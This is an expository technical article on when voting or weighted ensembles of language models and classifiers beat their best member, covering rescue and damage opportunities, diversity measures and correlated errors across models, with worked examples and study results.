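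Confidence scores can help decide which model to follow on each question. Suppose the stronger model is confident on half the questions, where it is 95% accurate, and unsure on the rest, where it is 60% accurate, for an overall accuracy of 77.5%. The weaker model is also confident on half the questions, and is 90% accurate on those and 50% accurate on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If each model's confidence and errors are independent of the other's, the weaker model is confident and the stronger one unsure on a quarter of the questions. Following the weaker model on those questions and the stronger one on all others raises the accuracy to 85%.

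Research on pairs of people has found a similar effect. *Does interaction matter?* describes earlier work in which always taking the more confident person's answer beat both individuals, even though the two did not discuss their answers. But the rule depends on confidence matching accuracy. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes studies by Koriat in which confidence was misleading and pairs did worse than individuals.

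Repeated sampling gives a vote comparable information. An answer that a model gives 23 times out of 24 is hard to outvote, but if the model's answers are split 9 to 8, two more votes for the runner-up are enough to change the outcome. Pooling can also elect an answer that neither model gave most often. Suppose one model answers X ten times, Y nine times and Z five times, and the other answers Z ten times, Y nine times and X five times. Y wins with 18 votes, while X and Z get 15 each.

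Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, measured how much accuracy a vote loses by counting only one answer from each model. They combined nine small language models on 1,560 questions. Using each model's full distribution over the possible answers, taken from its output probabilities or from eight samples, raised accuracy by 8.4 points over a majority vote. Weighting the models then added 5.5 points, bringing accuracy to 76.9%, two points above the best member. The plain majority vote must therefore have scored about 63%, far below the best member.

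### Counting rescued and damaged answers

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) derives a formula for the lift of a weighted vote between two models that answer each question many times. Each answer from the stronger model counts as one vote, each answer from the weaker model counts as x votes, and the answer with the most votes wins. When x is 2/3, the weaker model has 40% of the total vote. Suppose each model answers a question 24 times. The stronger model gives the right answer 9 times and one wrong answer 12 times, while the weaker model gives the right answer 18 times and that same wrong answer 3 times. The right answer gets 9 + (2/3 × 18) = 21 votes and the wrong one gets 12 + (2/3 × 3) = 14, so adding the weaker model corrects the stronger model's answer.

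A model used alone gives its own most common answer. Every question then belongs to one of four sets, and the letters stand for each set's share of all the questions:

| | Weaker model right | Weaker model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model right | c | d (damage opportunities) |
| Stronger model wrong | r (rescue opportunities) | z |

The stronger model's accuracy is p = c + d, and the weaker model's is q = c + r. Subtracting one from the other gives p − q = d − r, or

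d = r + (p − q)

The weaker model can spoil an answer when it is wrong and the stronger model is right, and it can correct one when the reverse is true. The share of questions where it can spoil the answer equals the share where it can correct it plus the accuracy gap between the models. This follows from arithmetic, without assuming that the models' errors are independent. If the gap is 20 percentage points, the first share is 20 points larger than the second, however diverse the models are.

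A vote doesn't turn every opportunity into a changed answer. Let α be the fraction of rescue opportunities where the vote ends up right, and γ the fraction of damage opportunities where it ends up wrong. Ali calls these conversion rates, and both depend on x. Two further rates cover the remaining sets. Pooling sometimes finds the right answer when both models are wrong, as in the example with X, Y and Z, and it can also spoil an answer that both models got right. If β and κ are the rates at which these happen, the exact lift is

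αr − γd + βz − κc

In Ali's data, βz and κc each averaged less than 0.12 points, so leaving them out costs little. Replacing d with r + (p − q) then gives

lift ≈ (α − γ)r − γ(p − q)

The weaker model can help only if voting turns a larger share of rescue opportunities into corrected answers than of damage opportunities into spoiled ones, and the difference must be large enough to make up for the accuracy gap. A higher rate of correction than of spoiling is plausible because a model's repeated answers tend to be more scattered when it is wrong, so its wrong answers are easier to outvote.

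The remaining step is to split r into its causes. If the two models' errors were independent, the weaker model would be right and the stronger one wrong on a fraction q(1 − p) of the questions. Real models overlap more than that. The usual measure of overlap is the correlation between the two models' records of right and wrong answers, but two models with different accuracies can't have identical records, so their correlation can't reach 1. Ali divides the correlation by the highest value that the two accuracies allow. The result, φ, is the accuracy-adjusted correlation, and it simplifies to

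φ = (c − pq) / (q(1 − p))

It is 1 when the weaker model is never right where the stronger one is wrong, 0 when the models are independent, and negative when they complement each other better than independent models would. Since c = q − r, rearranging gives r = q(1 − p)(1 − φ), and the final formula is

lift ≈ (α − γ) × q(1 − p)(1 − φ) − γ × (p − q)

### A near-equal partner and a more complementary one

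Ali estimated the conversion rates from 3,000 questions in SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions with four to ten options. When the weaker model had 40% of the vote, α averaged 0.338 and γ averaged 0.165 across all pairs. At these rates, the formula predicts a gain only if the accuracy gap is less than about 1.05 times r, so the share of questions that only the weaker model answers correctly must be at least roughly as large as the gap.

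Google's Gemma-4-31B was the most accurate model on these questions. The table compares Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral's Magistral-Small as possible partners for it. Qwen was almost as accurate as Gemma. Magistral was much weaker, but its adjusted correlation with Gemma was lower than Qwen's.

| | Gemma with Qwen | Gemma with Magistral |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's accuracy | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Partner's accuracy | 67.9% | 47.4% |
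| Adjusted correlation | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Rescue opportunities | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Damage opportunities | 8.3% | 27.6% |
| Predicted rescued answers | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Predicted damaged answers | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| Predicted lift | +1.1 points | −2.5 points |

Qwen's observed lift was 1.5 points, a little better than predicted. (Ali reports individual lifts only for the eight pairs that gained most, and Gemma with Magistral is not among them.)

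Magistral is more complementary to Gemma than Qwen is by Ali's measure, but it can correct fewer of Gemma's wrong answers because it gets fewer questions right. The larger problem is that it spoils answers Gemma got right. Even if the two models' errors were independent, the formula would still predict a loss of about one point. Breaking even would require an adjusted correlation of about −0.4, and the lowest value for any pair on SuperGPQA was 0.48.

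The unadjusted correlation would have exaggerated how much better Magistral complements Gemma than Qwen does. It is about 0.64 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma and Magistral, but much of that difference exists only because Magistral is less accurate. Two models with accuracies of 69.0% and 47.4% can have a correlation of at most 0.64.

An oracle that always chose the right model would gain the full 7.2 points from Qwen, so the vote captured about a fifth of the possible gain. Ali also shows that the possible gain can't exceed the smaller of q and 1 − p. If the pair's average accuracy stays the same, each additional point of accuracy gap lowers that limit by half a point.

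A weaker model was sometimes the better partner. DiffusionGemma-26B, which scored 54.9% alone, gained 1.7 points from Magistral. It gained 1.4 points from GPT-OSS-20B (49.5%) and at most 1.4 from Nemotron-3-Nano (50.7%), although both were more accurate than Magistral. Of the three, Magistral had the lowest adjusted correlation with DiffusionGemma, at 0.48. The formula had ranked GPT-OSS very slightly ahead of Magistral, so it is too coarse to decide close cases like this one. DiffusionGemma's best partner overall was GLM-4.7-Flash, the most accurate of the models weaker than DiffusionGemma, with a gain of 2.4 points.

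### How often the weaker model helped

Ali tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 20 to 31 billion parameters each. The questions included the SuperGPQA sample, the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 98 questions from five digital-forensics challenges. In the forensics tasks, models used software tools in an isolated environment to examine disk images and recorded network traffic, then wrote their answers as free text. Every model answered every question 24 times. For each of the 45 possible pairs of models, Ali compared the pair's vote with the 24-answer vote of its more accurate member.

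At the 40:60 split, most pairs lost accuracy or gained nothing on all three datasets. The table also gives each measure's rank correlation with the observed lift, where 1 means that the measure put the 45 pairs in exactly the right order and −1 means the reverse order.

| | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that gained | 20 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Rank correlation: formula | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
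| Rank correlation: rescue opportunities | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation: accuracy gap | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.80 |
| Rank correlation: adjusted correlation | −0.85 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

Ali kept the conversion rates from SuperGPQA when applying the formula to the other two datasets, so those columns test whether it transfers. The formula ranked the forensics pairs as well as the SuperGPQA pairs, even though the task was completely different. But counting rescue opportunities worked better than the formula on both multiple-choice datasets, and the accuracy gap alone was nearly as good on forensics. The formula's advantage is that it didn't fail badly on any dataset, because it includes both rescue and damage. The unadjusted correlation was almost useless on all three.

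Predicting the size of the lift was harder. On GPQA Diamond, the formula's typical error was 1.9 points, compared with 1.7 for predicting zero lift for every pair. Ali therefore recommends the formula for ranking pairs on new tasks, not for forecasting exact gains. The formula explains at least 96% of the variation in lift on every dataset when it uses each pair's own conversion rates. This confirms that the two omitted terms are small, but it isn't a prediction, because measuring those rates requires the results of the vote.

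The weight mattered as much as the choice of partner. Ali chose the 40:60 split because 40% was the largest share tested for the weaker model at which the average SuperGPQA pair still gained. With equal weights, the average pair lost 0.77 points. When Ali used 40% of the SuperGPQA questions to choose a separate weight for each pair, the average pair gained 0.51 points on the other 60%. In Ali's simulations, a weaker model with three quarters of the vote became harmful at an accuracy gap of about 2 points, while one with half the vote or less became harmful only at a gap of about 12.

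### A small weight that breaks ties

On the forensics questions, Qwen scored 31.1% and Gemma 22.4%, a gap of 8.7 points. Gemma was right where Qwen was wrong on only 2.6% of the questions. To beat Qwen alone, the vote would have to correct Qwen's answers on those questions at more than 4.4 times the rate at which it spoiled them on questions only Qwen got right. At the 40:60 split, the vote fell far short of that ratio, and the pair scored half a point less than Qwen alone. When each of Gemma's answers counted as four votes, the pair scored 8.7 points less than Qwen, the full gap between the two models.

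When each of Gemma's answers had a weight between 1/12 and 1/6, however, the same pair gained 1.5 points. At 1/12, Gemma's 24 answers together count as much as two of Qwen's. They can't overturn a clear preference, but they break ties between Qwen's answers. The damage rate was zero at these weights, so the accuracy gap no longer mattered.

The evidence for this gain is weak. The gain came from two questions in a single challenge, one of which earned only partial credit, and Ali's confidence interval for it reaches zero. For 35 of the 45 forensics pairs, no weight that Ali tried improved on the stronger model. The same was true of 11 pairs on GPQA Diamond. On that benchmark, Gemma and Qwen, the two most accurate models, did worse together than Gemma alone at every weight, although the pair had gained on SuperGPQA.

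### Small gains and the need for labels

The largest gain at the 40:60 split on SuperGPQA was 2.7 points, for Magistral and MedGemma-27B. These were the two weakest models, and together they scored about 50%, compared with Gemma's 69%. Choosing the pair with the largest gain can therefore mean choosing two poor models. Ali reports the same problem with groups of three. The largest gain on SuperGPQA was 3.7 points for a trio and 2.9 for a pair, but both groups were less accurate than the strongest single model. Adding a third model to the leading models brought almost no improvement.

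Asking Gemma each SuperGPQA question 24 times and taking its most common answer raised its accuracy from 66.1% to 69.0%. This was about twice the gain from adding Qwen. The pair also used 48 answers per question, while Gemma alone used 24.

The 45 pairs are less evidence than they seem, because they all come from the same ten models answering the same questions. The forensics votes also had an artificial advantage, because Ali counted all correct answers as the same answer, however the models worded them, while differently worded wrong answers split the vote. Nobody could group answers this way in real use without already knowing which were correct.

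The formula also requires labelled questions from the task, with answers from both models. If each model has answered each question several times, one can combine the answers and measure the lift directly. Ali found that even with only two answers from each model, this direct method ranked pairs better than the formula did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 against 0.73. The formula is most useful when each model has only one answer per question, as in ordinary benchmark results, because a weighted vote between two single answers always follows the stronger model, so there is no lift to measure.

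Accuracies, and therefore log-odds weights, can be estimated without labels. Under the heading "Correcting a True-False Exam Without an Answer Key", Grofman and colleagues describe Feld's theorem for approximating each voter's accuracy from how often that voter agrees with the majority. Rozza and colleagues use a more elaborate version for language models. They estimate the right answers from the models' weighted votes, then estimate each model's reliability from those answers, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. The resulting weights performed about as well as those fitted to labelled questions. But the method assumes that the models' mistakes are independent once the right answer is fixed. If several models favour the same wrong answer, their agreement can make them look reliable.

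## Measuring diversity, and why the measures mislead

Thirty models can form 4,060 different trios, so people who build ensembles would like a number that shows which models work well together without testing every combination. Researchers have proposed dozens of such diversity measures. Most depend on the models' accuracy as well as on where their mistakes fall, so a high score can simply mean that the models are often wrong.

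### Measures that rise with the number of mistakes

The common measures of diversity for a pair of models are calculated from the two-by-two table in the previous section. In that table, c is the share of questions both models get right, z is the share both get wrong, d is the share only the stronger model gets right, and r is the share only the weaker model gets right.

- Disagreement is d + r, the share of questions that exactly one model gets right.
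- Double fault is z, the share that both get wrong.
- The correlation of correctness is (cz − dr) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), where p and q are the two accuracies. It is 0 when the models' errors are independent and 1 when they miss exactly the same questions.

High disagreement is supposed to indicate diversity, as are low double fault and low correlation. Here are two invented pairs:

| | Accurate pair | Inaccurate pair |
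|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% |
| Both right | 81% | 48% |
| Disagreement | 18% | 24% |
| Double fault | 1% | 28% |
| Correlation of correctness | 0 | 0.5 |

The accurate models make their mistakes independently, while the inaccurate ones tend to fail together. Yet the inaccurate pair has the higher disagreement. Two models can only disagree if one of them makes a mistake, and the 90% models don't make many. Averaging the two error rates counts every shared mistake once and every other mistake half, so

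average error = double fault + disagreement/2

Disagreement therefore can't be more than twice the average error. That limit is 20% for the accurate pair, which almost reaches it, and 80% for the inaccurate pair.

Double fault has the opposite bias, since accurate models have fewer mistakes to share. Even if the 60% models were independent, both would be wrong on 16% of the questions. The correlation works well in this example but has problems when the two models differ in accuracy, so Ali adjusts it.

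Another remedy is to divide disagreement by average error, as Theisen and colleagues do. This ratio is 1.8 for the accurate pair and 0.6 for the inaccurate one, so the better pair ranks first. The ratio also bounds the benefit of voting in a "competent" ensemble, which is one where correct majorities of up to any given size are at least as common as wrong majorities of up to that size. Voting in such an ensemble cuts the average error by a proportion no larger than the ratio and, on yes-or-no questions, no smaller than the ratio minus one.

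Suppose two large, competent ensembles answer yes-or-no questions, one made of models like the accurate pair and the other of models like the inaccurate pair. Voting cuts the first ensemble's error by at least 80%, from 10% to 2% or less. It cuts the second's by at most 60%, from 40% to no less than 16%. The guarantee is weaker when there are more answer options. With ten options, the ratio must exceed about 1.44 to guarantee any improvement.

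In experiments by Theisen and colleagues, ensembles whose members were large enough to fit their training data perfectly gained less from voting, and their ratios tended to fall below 1. Ensembles of decision trees were the exception.

All of this concerns the average member. In the first section's example of one 90% model and two 60% models, the ratio is 1.04, yet the vote was less accurate than the best member. The ratio's definition allows the same member to be drawn twice, and the 1.04 figure includes those draws.

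### The same scores with opposite results

The best-known test of diversity measures is Kuncheva and Whitaker's *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (2003). It compares each of ten measures, including the three above, with the amount by which a majority vote beat its best member.

They began with simulated answers in which all members were about equally accurate and every pair about equally dependent. Every measure worked very well on these, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. Next they listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers could each get 18 out of 30 questions right, without requiring the pairs to be equally dependent. The correlations dropped to about 0.5 for nine of the measures and 0.74 for the tenth.

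Kuncheva and Whitaker then used real data to build 14,700 trios of classifiers that judged whether a breast tumour was benign or malignant. Each classifier in a trio used different measurements of the tumour. The correlations between the diversity measures and the gain from voting were now between 0.17 and 0.38 in size, which they considered too low to be useful for prediction. The correlation for double fault even had the wrong sign, since trios that shared more mistakes gained slightly more from voting. The gains and losses were small, and Kuncheva and Whitaker suggest that the measures may not be able to detect such small effects. But they add that the effects in practical problems are likely to be this small.

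Double fault predicts the vote's accuracy better than it predicts the vote's gain. In another of their experiments, with ensembles of nine neural networks that classified speech sounds, double fault's correlation with the vote's accuracy was −0.95. Shipp and Kuncheva also found that only two of ten measures, double fault and one other, had a reasonable link to a vote's accuracy. They weren't surprised, because both measures are indirectly tied to accuracy.

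In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues conjecture that when the neural networks in an ensemble fit their training data perfectly, the error rate of their vote is at most 4/3 times the rate at which two randomly drawn members are both wrong. The bound held for all but one of the ensembles of such networks they tested. It is useful for predicting a large ensemble's accuracy from a few of its members, but it doesn't show whether the ensemble will beat its best member.

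Durrant and Lim (2020) respond to the results on real data in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*. They point out that the earlier work had tested each measure in isolation, and they report a model that predicts a majority vote's accuracy "ridiculously well". But the model again predicts accuracy, not the gain over the best member.

Measures based on pairs can't determine the result of a vote even in principle. Consider two trios of models that are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions:

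| Models that are right | First trio | Second trio |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 40% of questions | 20% of questions |
| Exactly two | none | 60% |
| Exactly one | 60% | none |
| None | none | 20% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 40% | 80% |

If each model takes an equal share of the split votes, every pair in both trios has a disagreement of 40%, a double fault of 20% and a correlation of 0.17. None of the three measures can distinguish the trios, even though one trio's vote is twice as accurate as the other's.

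Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, explain the difference by separating two kinds of dissent. Take a single yes-or-no question and an odd number of voters. If the majority is right, the dissenters are the members who are wrong, so the average member's error is the share of dissenters, while the vote's error is zero. If the majority is wrong, the dissenters are the ones who are right. The vote's error is then 1, and the average member's error is 1 minus the share of dissenters. Averaging over all questions gives

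vote's error = average error − dissent from correct majorities + dissent from wrong majorities

Brown and Kuncheva call the first kind of dissent good diversity and the second bad diversity. In the first trio, the majority is wrong on 60% of the questions and one of the three models dissents each time, so the bad diversity is 20%. Adding that to the models' average error of 40% gives the vote's error of 60%. The second trio has 20% good diversity instead, which is subtracted, so its vote's error is 40% − 20% = 20%. In any trio, pairwise disagreement is exactly twice the sum of the two kinds of diversity, but the vote depends on the difference between them.

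They also describe this in terms of wasted votes. A correct vote is wasted if the majority is wrong anyway, or if the majority would have been right without it. The first trio wastes as many correct votes as is possible for three models that are each 60% accurate. If no correct votes were wasted, exactly two models would be right on 90% of the questions and none on the rest, so the vote would be 90% accurate.

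Less accurate members allow more of both kinds of dissent. Brown and Kuncheva simulated ensembles of random classifiers that were barely better than a coin toss and compared them with ensembles drawn from the most accurate quarter of a larger pool. Voting improved the random ensembles more, but they still made more errors than the selected ones.

Telling the two kinds of dissent apart requires knowing the right answers. Wood and colleagues prove that this is true for any combiner when answers are scored as right or wrong. For example, if three members answer yes, yes and no, the majority vote is yes. If the right answer is yes, the members' average error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0, so voting reduces error by 1/3. If the right answer is no, the average error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1, so voting increases error by 1/3. The members' answers are the same in both cases, so no measure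 calculated from those answers alone can give the effect of their disagreement.

### A trade-off to manage

For other ways of scoring predictions, such a calculation is possible. The ambiguity decomposition already provides one for squared error, and Wood and colleagues extend it to a large family of error measures. Their result concerns the error one would expect over all the training sets that the models might have received:

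expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the error that no model could avoid. A model's bias is the error of its typical prediction, which is a kind of average of its predictions over the possible training sets. Its variance is how much its predictions scatter around the typical one as the training set changes. Diversity is how much the members' predictions differ from the ensemble's, averaged over training sets.

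The formula requires a combiner that suits the error measure. For squared error, this is the ordinary average. For cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, it is the geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two models put the chance of rain at 70% and 97%, this gives about 90%, compared with 83.5% for the ordinary average. People often use the ordinary average with cross-entropy anyway. The ensemble's error is still no higher than the members' average error, but the term that replaces diversity depends on the right answers.

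Because diversity has a minus sign, it may seem that one should have as much of it as possible. Wood and colleagues reject this. More diversity lowers the error only if bias and variance stay the same, and most ways of making models more diverse change those too. For models of the same kind, diversity can't even exceed the average variance, so beyond a certain point more diversity requires less stable members. (Models of different kinds can have more, because their typical predictions also differ.)

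Diversity can increase without affecting the formula's other two terms, average bias and average variance. This happened when Wood and colleagues trained decision trees on random resamples of the same data and added more of them, so the whole improvement came from diversity. When they changed the depth of the trees, all three terms changed. They also compared ensembles of small and larger neural networks at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the ensemble of larger ones did better because their bias and variance were so much lower.

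Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested the trade-off directly in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. Normally each network in an ensemble learns only to predict the right labels. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the networks for making different predictions, and tried four versions of this term on 574 ensembles of image classifiers.

Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, normal training gave 71.5% accuracy. A moderate reward for disagreement lowered this to 71.1%, and a strong one to 70.2%. Penalising disagreement left 74% of the large-network ensembles about as good as before or better.

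Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large networks are already right, and confident, about most images. On those images, a network can only disagree by becoming less sure of the right answer or by giving a wrong one. A useful reward would create disagreement only where the ensemble is about to make a mistake, but that would require knowing in advance where the mistakes are. To check their explanation, they looked at the images on which the reward had created the most disagreement. A normally trained ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

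If this is the reason, the problem should be smaller when the reward has fewer confident, correct answers to disrupt, and it was. Large networks that predicted numbers could benefit from the reward, since one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The reward also did less harm to networks trained to be less confident.

Abe and colleagues also studied whether diversity helps when it doesn't require worse members. They formed well over a thousand ensembles of four networks, using 31 network designs for one image dataset and 92 for ImageNet. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those that mixed designs did slightly better than those that repeated one. But choosing better members helped much more, and the best ensembles had very little diversity. This is good evidence against preferring a diverse group of mediocre networks to a less diverse group of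 excellent ones. It is less relevant to adding one weaker model to a strong one, because each mixed ensemble contained only networks of similar accuracy.

Later work supports the explanation more than it supports giving up on diversity. Abe and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jeffares and others in which one of these training methods could go wrong even with small models or numerical predictions. But in 2026 Baek and colleagues published D-FUSEr, a method that improves language models' majority vote by changing how their errors are distributed. The paper's title begins "Diverse failure, unified success", which suggests that the models should differ when they are wrong and agree when they are right, a more selective goal than general disagreement.

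### Every trio from three pools of language models

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, first posted July 2026) examines majority votes among language models not trained to work together. Kim used three sets of questions: MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; TruthfulQA, which has multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions; and MuSiQue, which requires models to combine facts from several paragraphs and write a short answer. For each set, Kim formed every possible trio of models and compared its vote with its best member.

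| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Questions | 453 | 400 | 578 |
| Trios | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Trios where another member could correct the best | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trios where the vote beat the best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Average gain from voting | −3.7 points | −2.7 points | −7.1 points |
| Damaged answers per rescued answer | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

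In every trio, at least one of the other members got something right that the best member got wrong. But a vote can correct the best member's mistake only if both of the others are right, and votes overturned its right answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong ones. Groups of four never beat their best member, though Kim counted tied votes as wrong.

The MuSiQue figure comes from lenient scoring, because Kim counted an answer as correct whenever two members were right, even if they had worded it differently. When Kim instead counted votes for the answers as written, only 3 of the 1,140 trios gained. The TruthfulQA results are from November 2026 and replace an earlier test in which the right answer was always the first option.

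These percentages describe trios picked at random, with an equal vote for each member. On MMLU-Pro, the models' accuracies ranged from 49% to 85%, so many trios joined a strong model to two much weaker ones, which nobody would do on purpose. The questions were also easier than average, because Kim kept only those on which every model gave a readable answer. Using only the 19 models common to all three pools barely changed the percentages, which became 10.0%, 4.3% and 0.7%.

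Kim also ran a less demanding comparison, choosing each trio's best member on a random half of the questions and comparing it with the vote on the other half. Averaged over 20 random splits, the vote now won in 16.2% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 12.8% on TruthfulQA and 3.4% on MuSiQue. In roughly one case in seven, the member chosen on the first half was no longer the best on the second, so the vote had a weaker model to beat but was itself no better.

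### What remains after allowing for accuracy

For trios, the gain from voting follows exactly from three numbers. Let B be the best member's accuracy, D the average double fault over the three pairs, and F the share of questions that all three members get wrong. The vote is wrong when exactly two members are wrong, which happens on a share T of the questions, or when all three are, so its error is T + F. Now add up the double faults of the three pairs. A question that exactly two members miss counts once in this sum, because only one pair shares the mistake. A question that all three miss counts three times. The sum is therefore

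3D = T + 3F

This makes T equal to 3D − 3F and the vote's error equal to 3D − 2F. Subtracting the best member's accuracy from the vote's accuracy gives

gain = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

In the two trios with 60% models, B is 0.6 and D is 0.2. F is zero in the first trio, where the gain is −0.2, and 0.2 in the second, where the gain is +0.2. Questions that all three models get wrong increase the gain only when D stays the same, because fewer of the models' shared mistakes are then left to outvote a correct member on other questions.

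Since D appears in the formula with a minus sign, a negative link between double fault and gain is partly just arithmetic. Kim therefore asked how strong each measure's link was once accuracy was taken into account. Besides disagreement and double fault, the audit covers three measures:

- "Strict diversity" is the share of questions that a pair does not both get right.
- Error overlap is the share of a pair's missed questions that both missed.
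- Focal diversity is based on how many of the other members fail when a given member fails.

The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the gain, before and after controlling for the trio's best and average accuracy.

| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.68, then 0.32 | −0.57, then 0.24 | −0.43, then 0.01 |
| Disagreement | −0.69, then 0.29 | −0.62, then 0.25 | −0.59, then −0.13 |
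| Double fault | −0.48, then −0.40 | −0.30, then −0.52 | −0.18, then −0.18 |
| Error overlap | 0.52, then −0.21 | 0.54, then −0.18 | 0.52, then 0.16 |
| Focal diversity | −0.49, then 0.11 | −0.50, then 0.09 | −0.60, then −0.34 |

Before the control, the numbers mostly reflect the poor performance of trios with inaccurate members, which makes diversity look harmful and shared mistakes look helpful. Strict diversity is the clearest case. It equals twice the average error minus double fault. Its correlation with average error was between 0.97 and 0.99 on all three sets of questions, so choosing models by this measure would in effect mean choosing the least accurate ones.

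After the control, most of the links on the two multiple-choice sets change sign, and among trios of similar accuracy, the more diverse ones tend to gain more. But the links are modest, and many are uncertain. Kim repeated the calculation with random subsets of the models to see how much the results depended on the pool. The links for strict diversity, disagreement and double fault held up on MMLU-Pro, but only double fault's did on TruthfulQA. On MuSiQue, only focal diversity's held up, and there the more diverse trios tended to gain less. Controlling for the accuracy of all three members weakened double fault's link further, to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07 on the three sets.

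Kim also tested whether the measures could predict the gain on new questions, calculating the accuracies and measures on half of the questions and the gain on the other half. The best and average accuracy alone explained 54% of the variation in gain on MMLU-Pro, 39% on TruthfulQA and 59% on MuSiQue. Adding a diversity measure raised these figures by at most six percentage points. When Kim used the accuracies of all three members instead, none of the five measures improved the prediction by even a tenth of a point.

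## Errors that models share, and the limit they set

Two models miss the same question when neither has learned what the answer requires, or when both have learned the same misleading shortcut. Either is more likely the more their training has in common. The training data limit what a model can know. The training objective, the score that training is meant to improve, affects which patterns in the data are worth learning. The architecture, or design of the network, makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Models from the same developer often share all three, and some are modified versions of the same base model.

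### Image models with different training

Early evidence from image classification suggested that weaker models had little to add. In a 2019 study by Mania and others, accurate models rarely made mistakes that less accurate ones avoided. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2022), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, wondered whether this was only because the best models of the time had all learned in much the same way. They collected 82 models and paired ResNet-50, a typical network for classifying photographs, with partners that differed from it in one of five ways:

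- the same network, trained again from a different random start
- the same architecture with different training settings, such as the learning rate (51 models)
- a different architecture (17 models)
- a different training objective on the same data (2 models)
- a different and much larger set of training data (12 models)

Every model in the main comparisons had an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%, so differences in accuracy could explain little. The disagreement measure from the previous section, the share of photographs that only one model of the pair got right, rose with each step down the list.

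The ensembles also improved with each step, for two reasons. Suppose a pair disagrees in this way on a share I of the photographs, and the ensemble gets a fraction k of those right. The average member gets half of them right. If combining changes nothing on the other photographs, the ensemble beats its average member by

(k − ½) × I

The gain is one point with 10% disagreement and a k of 60%, and five points with 20% disagreement and a k of 75%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that both I and k rose as the training methods diverged. They combined the models' calibrated confidence scores, so the more confident model's prediction usually prevailed when the models disagreed, and differently trained models tended to be confident about different things. One version of CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature photographs.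 Two copies of ResNet-50 showed hardly any such specialisation.

The partner that differed most from ResNet-50 was ALIGN, which learned from images and captions. ResNet-50 scored 76.5% alone and ALIGN scored 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. A second ResNet-50 would have been about a point more accurate than ALIGN, but partners that similar to the first model helped least.

A larger accuracy gap didn't rule out a gain either. BiT-1k, which has 82.9% accuracy alone, reached 86.7% when combined with models that scored no higher than 77.4%. That was the best result among the ensembles tested, so a builder choosing members in advance should expect somewhat less. The study also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from new data and how much from a new objective, because the models that disagreed most with ResNet-50 tended to differ from it in both.

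### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Most language models learn in a similar way from similar text, even when they come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' errors are, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The data covered 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Counting all agreement would have made any two accurate models look alike, since both are usually right.

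If two models picked wrong options at random, they would give the same answer to a third of the questions they both got wrong on Helm, where every question has four options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten, they would agree on 12.7%. The actual averages were 60% on Helm and 42.3% on Hugging Face. All of the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the Helm pairs agreed more often than chance.

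This is enough to undo one of the voting gains calculated earlier, in which adding two 60% voters to an 80% voter raised accuracy to 82.9% on four-option questions. That calculation assumed that when both weaker voters are wrong, they choose the same wrong option a third of the time. If they do so 60% of the time, they outvote the stronger voter's right answer more often, and accuracy falls to 79.5%.

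Some models share errors for an obvious reason. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong, and one is a vision model based on the other, which handles only text. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Choosing models from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

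A regression on all the pairs separates the effects of developer, base architecture and accuracy. On Hugging Face, pairs from the same developer agreed on 6.6 percentage points more of their shared errors than otherwise similar pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture agreed on 7.6 points more. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points.

More accurate models also agreed more on their errors after the regression controlled for these other factors. If two Helm models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 13.5 points more agreement than for two average models. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds 5 points. The Helm figure may be too high because many Helm models are proprietary, so the regression couldn't include their base architecture. If some of the most accurate models share an undisclosed origin, the regression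 would attribute the resulting agreement to their accuracy.

The result was similar in a smaller dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. The more accurate models' ratings differed from human ratings in more similar ways, while having the same developer made no clear difference.

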